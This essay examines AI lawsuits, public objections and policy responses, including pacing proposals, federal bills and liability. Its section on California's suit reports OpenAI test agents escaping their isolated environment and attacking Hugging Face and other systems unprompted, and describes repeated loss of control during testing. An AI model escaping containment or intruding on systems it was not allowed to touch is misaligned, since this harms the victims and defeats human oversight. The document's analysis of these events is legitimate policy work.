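Besides families, at least eight states had sued OpenAI by mid-November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children, gives adults dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or harm others, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Florida sued first, on June 1. It wants a court order against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as damages, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

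Most of these suits treat the chatbot as a product. Under strict liability, even a careful manufacturer can be responsible for injuries from a defective product. A plaintiff may argue that the design was dangerous or that the company failed to warn users.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to accept that so early in the case. If other courts accept it, they may have trouble ordering companies to change their models' output. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death and pointed out that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It says it has built protections for children into the product and will keep improving it.

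### False statements

Suits over false statements are also about model behavior. A Minnesota business, LTL LED, alleges that Google's AI search summaries contained a false claim that a state attorney general was suing the business. An accurate summary would have prevented the complaint.

Defamation plaintiffs can lose even when the model was plainly wrong. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by a man named Walters, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about its accuracy and OpenAI had worked to reduce errors. The person who received the false answer also knew it was false and never republished it, so the ruling may not help companies much in other cases. Ryan and colleagues advise companies to document their efforts to reduce errors, since courts now consider those efforts.

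### Sexual deepfakes

Product liability suits against AI companies were at first mostly about deaths but now also cover sexual deepfakes, according to White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*. Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos that show real people naked or in sexual acts, usually without their consent.

The counterfactual test gives different results for different software. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. The sites worked as their operators intended, and more convincing images would have hurt the victims more. The city wanted the sites shut down, and improving their models would not have met that demand.

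A general-purpose image generator may produce the same picture even though its developer prohibits it. The victim then objects to the model's behavior, and a filter that blocked such requests would have protected her. The law may still hold the person who requested the image responsible.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. No one had told them to. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

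California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Bonta cites similar intrusions by OpenAI's agents that were discovered later, including into foreign government databases that held health information and into OpenAI's own systems. According to Bonta, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

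The suit is the clearest case of a government treating an AI system's own behavior as a public danger. The attack would not have happened if the agents had behaved as OpenAI intended. OpenAI doesn't dispute that the technology failed. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described the problem as "misaligned model activity" and said every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to Boone.

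Concern about the attack also extends well beyond California. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Republican-led Alabama opened its own investigation in August. OpenAI said that month that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

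Bonta nevertheless attributes the break-in to the company's decisions, as Luccioni and LaCroix do. He rejects "rogue" AI as the cause and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." He alleges that OpenAI removed protections from the models it was testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and put growth ahead of safety.

The case rests on two legal theories. The first is unfair competition, based partly on the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. That claim would survive even if every AI agent behaved perfectly, because a false promise about oversight would still be deceptive. The second is public nuisance, which covers conditions that endanger the whole community.

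Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the risky practices. Alignment training that kept agents within their instructions would address the underlying danger, as would stronger containment and monitoring, which protect the public even when that training fails. These measures would not make OpenAI more open with investigators, whom Bonta accuses it of obstructing. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office, and no court has yet assessed either account.

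The suit also brings objections to the pace of AI into court. Bonta criticizes how fast OpenAI is developing AI and quotes current and former employees who warn that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Most people who share that fear have no grounds to sue, but a state can argue that the company's conduct already endangers the public.

### Hiring and insurance

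According to Ryan and colleagues, new lawsuits increasingly target the organizations that use AI, not just the developers. Many plaintiffs in these suits lost a job opportunity or a benefit after software assessed them, and it is often unclear whether they want a better algorithm or a human to make the decision.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, a maker of personnel systems, and got none. He sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The judge accepted that a software vendor can act as an employer's agent and be liable itself, even though employers make the hiring decisions. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country, potentially millions of them, to join the age claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

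American law generally lets employers reject people by machine as long as they don't discriminate. But an applicant might resent an automated rejection even from an unbiased system. One of Mobley's rejections arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. Someone who mainly wants a person to read their résumé has to sue over bias, which makes an objection to deploying the software look like a complaint about the model.

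A class action against another hiring company, Eightfold AI, avoids this problem. The plaintiffs argue that its platform is like a credit bureau, so the company must disclose its reports and get applicants' consent. Under that theory, Eightfold could break the law even if its software were unbiased.

The case against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, comes closest to a demand that humans make the decisions. In 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued over an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long older patients will need care after leaving the hospital. They alleged that the company used it to cut off coverage against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care and that the company's medical directors decide what to cover.

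The families alleged an error rate of more than 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But they also estimated that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients probably have unusually strong cases, so the figure can't show that 90% of all denials were wrong.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because of federal Medicare law but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. The company had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families object to the software's errors, but if they can prove that it made the decisions instead, UnitedHealth may have broken that promise even when the software was right.

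### Which grievances reach a court

Unlike most people with a grievance about AI, owners of registered copyrights can claim a set sum per work under American law, normally at least $750, without proving how much money they lost. Anthropic paid $3,000 per book, four times that minimum. If a court found that OpenAI had infringed all 10.8 million works in the publishers' suits and counted each one separately, the minimum would be about $8.1 billion.

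Sums like these attract lawyers who work for a share of the award. In the Anthropic settlement, the judge set aside roughly $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Large media companies can pay for years of litigation themselves.

A copywriter whose employer replaces her with a chatbot usually has no comparable legal claim. American employers can generally lay people off for any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise illegal, including to replace them with software. Job loss, one of the most common fears in polls, therefore hardly appears in lawsuits against AI companies. Many of the suits instead concern the use of people's work to train AI, which rarely comes up in polls.

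Fear of job loss may be part of what motivates the copyright cases. Copyright owners say AI companies use their work to generate competing content that threatens their livelihoods, according to Claims Journal. An illustrator who can't sue over lost commissions may still be able to sue a developer for copying her drawings.

The law may cover only part of even a specific injury. In 2025, a judge dismissed most of the federal claims brought by voice actors who accused the startup Lovo of cloning their voices, but let them proceed with claims based on their contracts and New York's publicity law. Drivers and suspects who sue over cameras and face recognition mostly sue the police, so counts of suits against AI companies leave out most of their cases.

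The need to show a traceable injury also favors lawsuits about chatbots. A family can produce a record of what the model wrote to their child, but someone who believes that years of using chatbots have weakened their judgment has no such record and no obvious moment of harm. Pi and colleagues found that a traceable injury helps challengers outside court too.

State attorneys general can correct some of this imbalance, because they don't need an injured client or a share of the damages. But most are elected, so they have reason to choose cases that voters will notice, such as harm to children or a spectacular break-in. The suits by Florida and California suggest that officials in both parties see political value in challenging how AI models behave.

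Confidential settlements limit what lawsuits can show about plaintiffs' demands. In one of the leading wrongful death cases against an AI company, the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle but did not disclose the terms, according to White & Case. The family's original demands are public, but outsiders can't tell whether they gave up a demand for a safer chatbot in exchange for money.

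## What the pattern implies for AI safety work

Much AI safety research tries to fix problems by changing the AI itself and its safeguards. This work could give the Raine family much of what they want from OpenAI, but it offers almost nothing to a novelist whose books are already in a training dataset or a nurse whose hospital is laying her off.

### Which responses meet which objections

People have asked for seven kinds of response to AI: model-level fixes, contract terms, copyright and privacy law, liability (making companies pay for harm), limits on who may use AI and for what, siting rules for data centers, and limits on the pace of development. The matrix below rates how far each would resolve a typical objection if it worked as planned. The ratings are judgments based on the polls, contracts and lawsuits, not measurements.

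| Objection | Model-level fix | Contract terms | Copyright and privacy law | Liability | Limits on use | Siting rules | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behavior | Mostly | Partly | A little | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Ownership | A little | Partly | Partly | A little | A little | A little | Can worsen |
| Deployment | Usually worsens | Mostly, for union members | A little | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly |
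| Surveillance | Usually worsens | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No | A little |
| Infrastructure | A little | Partly | No | A little | A little | Mostly | Partly |
| Pace | Partly | No | No | Partly | A little | Partly | Mostly |

The ratings for model-level fixes have the following reasons.

- *Model behavior.* The complaint is about what the system did, so changing the system usually resolves it. The main exception is behavior that the company wanted, such as a chatbot that agrees with everything.
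- *Ownership.* A filter can stop a chatbot from reciting song lyrics, but it can't undo the copying that trained the model. A better model also competes harder with the people whose work went into it.
- *Deployment.* Fewer mistakes make an AI system a more attractive replacement for staff. People who mainly fear being wrongly refused a benefit would still gain from greater accuracy.
- *Surveillance.* Better recognition prevents some false arrests but makes everyone easier to track. A developer could train a general-purpose model to refuse such work, but a company that sells tracking has no reason to.
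- *Infrastructure.* An efficient model needs less electricity for each answer. If it needs half as much but people ask for three times as many answers, total use rises by 50%.
- *Pace.* Proof that advanced AI will stay under control would satisfy some people who want to slow down. It would not satisfy those who want time to retrain or to pass laws, and a developer that trusts its safeguards may release new models sooner.

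Limits on pace can worsen objections about ownership because the leading companies would keep the best models while newcomers waited. Siting rules help slightly with those objections because a town can demand a share of the revenue. Privacy law can help someone correct a false record, but it can't help them correct a chatbot's bad advice.

Model-level fixes usually worsen two kinds of objection, but they address objections to model behavior better than any other response. A court can make a company pay damages for a death, and a law can keep teenagers off a chatbot, but adults who keep using it still need it to respond safely.

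### How an obedient model can still displace, track and enrich

Suppose a developer built a model that never made a mistake and always did what its owner asked. A hospital could use it to run a ward with half the nurses. Police could use it to follow every car in a city, and the developer would collect a fee from both. None of this would be an alignment failure as developers usually define it. A more obedient model gives more power to whoever gives it orders, which is what many people already object to.

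Some people who worry a lot about AI catastrophe accept part of this argument. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that for today's systems "safeguards do solve most of the problems, leaving the economic and social impacts." Those impacts include job loss and inequality, two common fears in polls.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that most safety questions can't be answered by looking at the model alone. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is mainly about misuse. Whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email asks someone to click a link, as many legitimate emails do, and the malicious content is on the linked page. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

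A similar point applies to disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading posts contributed about 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could therefore use a perfectly truthful model to summarize real news stories, then add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defenses where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners. They also want outsiders to lead the testing, because developers have a reason to avoid tests that might force them to admit their models are useful to hackers.

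The same reasoning applies to complaints the essay doesn't discuss. A request to summarize a patient's records looks the same whether the hospital plans to give nurses more time with patients or to employ fewer nurses. Even if the model had information about those plans, few developers would want it to refuse.

The essay supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children. They also consider it a problem with the model when it reproduces memorized copyrighted text, and they think studying models makes sense when people rely on them for legal or medical advice. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor concede nearly as much, and the two sides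 differ mainly in emphasis.

AI agents have also changed the argument since 2024. An agent that writes the email and builds the fake web page has information about much more of the crime, although a careful criminal could divide the work among several agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't following anyone's malicious request, so a model's limited information about its user's purpose doesn't explain that attack.

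Sociotechnical safety research studies an AI system together with the people who use it and the institutions that run it. For example, suppose police use face recognition software that names the wrong person in ten of every 100 cases. Officers catch eight of those errors, and the other two lead to wrongful arrests. A new version makes only four errors per 100 cases, but officers have learned to trust it and catch just one. Wrongful arrests rise to three, although a test of the software alone would show only that it had improved.

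Researchers who take this approach would also ask why the Kentucky detective who arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio didn't follow department policy. They might recommend requiring a second officer's signature or adopting a rule that a judge could enforce. But an institution can ignore such advice. An employer might keep the time limits in its call-center software because they save money, even if a study shows that they make nurses hurry frightened patients.

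### The case for working on models anyway

Safety researchers can reply that they never set out to address the most common complaints. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among AI's main risks, but most model-level research is about the first three.

The number of people who complain about a harm is a poor measure of how bad it could be. A disaster that would kill a million people and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year causes 1,000 deaths a year on average, yet there is a 98% chance that 20 years will pass without it. During those years nobody would have a death to complain about, so a society that allocated its safety budget by number of complaints would spend nothing on preventing the disaster.

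This example shows only that a risk can be severe even if people rarely complain about it, not that the risk from AI is severe. There is no agreed figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so researchers who rank it above job loss rely on their own estimates. The public may also reasonably care about who bears a risk and who agreed to it, which a count of expected deaths leaves out.

Many people object to how models behave, including poll respondents who distrust AI's answers and families who sue over chatbots. So the claim that safety research ignores the public is a poor description of work on chatbots and rogue agents. It is more accurate as a complaint about how little research addresses ownership and deployment.

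The most important reply is that the other six responses work only while people control the AI. SAG-AFTRA's right to take a studio to arbitration over a synthetic performer is useful because the studio can stop using the performer. A court order to delete data works only if the company's systems carry out the deletion. Laws against hacking didn't stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If future models could evade their owners' control more thoroughly, an employer might sign a strong contract and be unable to keep it.

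Control is therefore necessary for the other responses, but it doesn't put any of them in place. Most of the systems that workers and residents oppose today already do roughly what their owners want. Reliable control over a future superintelligence would prevent something worse from happening to a copywriter who has lost her job, but it wouldn't undo that loss.

Model-level research may also have drawbacks for people who think AI is moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top," in which the company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. But he acknowledges that the strategy works best for a leading company and that staying in the lead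 speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety.

### Safety research on power and institutions

Some researchers study catastrophic risks that could arise even if AI models behave well. Those working on gradual disempowerment, a term Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced in 2025, examine how people could lose influence over their societies without any AI system rebelling.

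The process could begin with ordinary business decisions. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have practical reasons to respond to what people want. Those reasons weaken as AI takes over more of the work. For example, if a writers' strike would cost studios $10 million a day without AI, it would cost them only $2 million a day once AI can do 80% of the writing. The writers would lose most of their leverage even though they still had the right to strike. Citizens could likewise lose leverage over a government that no longer depends on their labor for revenue.

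This agenda overlaps with public objections to deployment and ownership much more than alignment training does. However, the agenda and the objections don't always call for the same remedy. A monthly payment funded by AI profits might satisfy someone who fears poverty, but it would leave that person dependent on whoever controls the payments.

OpenAI's leaders now make a related argument in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote its warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" may be beyond human control if people can't understand it. Under the proposal, labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before they cross the next capability threshold. That requirement could address the fear of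 losing control, but it doesn't regulate who owns the permitted systems or whom they may replace.

### What the pacing proposals would change

"Pacing" the frontier means choosing how fast the most advanced AI improves. Employees of the leading companies asked for tools to do this in July's open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that people haven't agreed on what pacing means in practice, so supporters may claim benefits it wouldn't bring and opponents may attack plans nobody has made. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when AI above a set level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. They acknowledge many possible reasons for pacing but design their proposals around existential risk.

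Amodei's November essay outlines five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

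The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to investor pressure to release new models. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei says freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

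*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. The AI Futures Project, which models how AI speeds up AI research, published the analysis. The median estimates are below.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
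| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain. The one for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this figure is slightly too low.

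An accountant who fears being replaced would gain less than half a year from even the longer wait. It would also restrict only the use of a new model in AI development, so a company could sell the same model to the accountant's employer on the first day. The waiting period would help society prepare for job losses only if someone used those months to prepare.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks researchers need many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small." Their dispute is largely about how quickly developers can learn to control advanced AI, and neither position depends on how the public ranks its objections to AI.

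### Federal bills and the objections they would meet

Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals before it by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight," which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.
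- *The MONITOR Act* would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- *The FRONTIER Act* would rely on independent organizations to evaluate models and would set no binding federal safety standards.

The draft SAFE AI Act is the only one with formal support from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Much could change in that time if Lifland's or Amodei's timelines are right.

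The draft would also make developers liable for "unintended" actions that their models take against third parties. The word "unintended" has the same effect as the counterfactual test. Hugging Face could benefit from such a rule because OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack, but a nurse laid off after her hospital bought an AI system could not, because the system would be working as intended. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, under which companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and he doesn't think compliance with a new AI law should protect them from lawsuits.

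The table shows which objections each proposal would address, based on its main provisions.

| Proposal | Model behavior | Pace | Deployment | Ownership and surveillance | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Yes | Partly | Only by delay | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Yes, if the regulator sets limits | Only by delay | No | No |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Partly | Only by delay | No | No |
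| FRONTIER Act | Partly | A little | Only by delay | No | No |
| Data center moratorium | No | A little | No | No | Yes, where it applies |

These gaps don't necessarily mean legislators have ignored the other objections. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so states could still regulate hiring software or license plate cameras. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but it generally let states regulate how AI is deployed and used, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further in most areas.

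*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September senators expected no early vote on three other proposals: John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders' ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress might plausibly have passed before the midterms was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs. The objection closest to action in Congress was therefore about infrastructure, even though AI executives were warning of catastrophe.

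The White House has moved faster by using voluntary agreements and deadlines. On September 29, the leading labs signed an accord at the White House to regulate themselves, and a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Audits could catch dangerous behavior, but they don't give illustrators a say in how their drawings are used.

### Data center moratoria as a brake

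Training advanced models requires enormous computing power, so a town that bans data centers because of noise may also slow AI development slightly. Such bans could therefore help people who want a pause in that development, even if the bans' supporters have never thought about superintelligence.

The effect is probably small so far, since opponents have stopped only a small share of planned projects. A company that one town turns away can also build in another, in which case the refusal doesn't slow AI down.

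Even a national moratorium on new data centers would be a poorly targeted way to slow AI development. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers. With computing power scarce, a company might cut its free chatbot before the research that pause campaigners fear most. The moratorium would also affect hospitals, banks and film streaming, which depend on data centers. And it would lose much of its local support once developers agreed to pay for their own power and found a quieter cooling system.

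Lifland favors a more targeted measure, a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. The cap would apply to a company wherever it built its data centers. But it would not protect residents from data centers that only run existing models, so safety advocates and residents would have to bargain for both the cap and limits on data centers.

### Shared demands and the argument over distraction

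AI campaigners often divide into a safety camp, which fears for humanity's survival, and an ethics camp, which is concerned with harms people already experience. Frieda Lurken of Pull The Plug told Transformer that both have good points and "don't have to be played out against each other." The joint London march in February united them behind the words "slow down." Global Action Plan, which coordinated British protests against data centers the same weekend, supported the march.

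A shared demand is more useful if meeting it would help everyone who makes it. Liability comes closer to this than a pause does, and it was much more popular than slowing development in Anthropic's survey. A bereaved parent, a wrongly arrested driver and a company attacked by AI agents could all benefit from better access to the courts. But a coalition would have to decide whether liability covers harm from systems that work as intended. If it doesn't, workers who lose their jobs to them would gain nothing from the campaign.

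Both camps can also support "human oversight" while wanting different things. Under the SAFE AI Act, human oversight would keep people in charge of AI research. The California Nurses Association wants nurses to decide whether and how a hospital uses AI. Independent evaluators could serve both camps if Congress let them examine a model's effects on patients and staff as well as its abilities.

Critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that it reduces readers' concern about those harms, but they didn't study legislators. The three frontier bills are mostly about severe risks, which supports the critics. But states and towns passed rules on data centers and dropped license plate cameras when warnings about extinction were loudest. Congress had passed little on either extinction risk or present harms, so its record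 can't show that one displaced the other.

### Regulatory capture and reassurance

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of attempting it. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that only large labs can absorb. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but half at one that earns $20 million. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would reduce the burden on startups but wouldn't address the risk from small models.

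Others think the companies want rules that are too weak. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) described a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. In his November essay, Amodei asks for considerably stronger rules, including the power to block training. Whether Anthropic lobbies for a bill that strong will be better evidence of its intentions than the draft or the essay.

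Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and technology, considers Amodei's sincerity irrelevant. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out in a summary of that argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei's worries didn't delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between voluntary monitoring and bank supervision, because bank regulators can impose serious penalties. The journalist Timothy Noah also wants regulation that isn't left to Anthropic and OpenAI, in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026).

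Karpf's criticism is about who decides, which makes it an ownership objection. Amodei later proposed mandatory rules and government power to block models, which addresses part of that criticism, but the companies would still own the models and keep the profits.

Visible model-level fixes could also reassure people about problems that the fixes don't address. If a company publishes impressive safety tests, officials may pay less attention to its training data or to layoffs by its customers. An opinion article from AlgoSoc (2023) complained that the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park looked increasingly like "safety washing." Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that treating safety as a property of the model appeals to companies because they would be liable only when a model's safeguards failed, while others would bear the consequences of everything done with a model that worked.

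There is little direct evidence that reassurance of this kind works. San Diego's council, for example, voted to shut off its Flock cameras despite the company's new privacy controls. In Gallup's polls, Americans' opinion of AI's overall effects barely changed as their confidence in its abilities grew.

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, AI safety rules reduced opposition to a local data center, even though those rules would not have made the building quieter or reduced its water use. This is the best sign that safety measures can make people accept something else they dislike. The poll tested legal rules rather than changes to a model, but if a company's own safety announcements can shift opinion even half as much, residents could drop a complaint about their water supply because of a promise about how a chatbot behaves.
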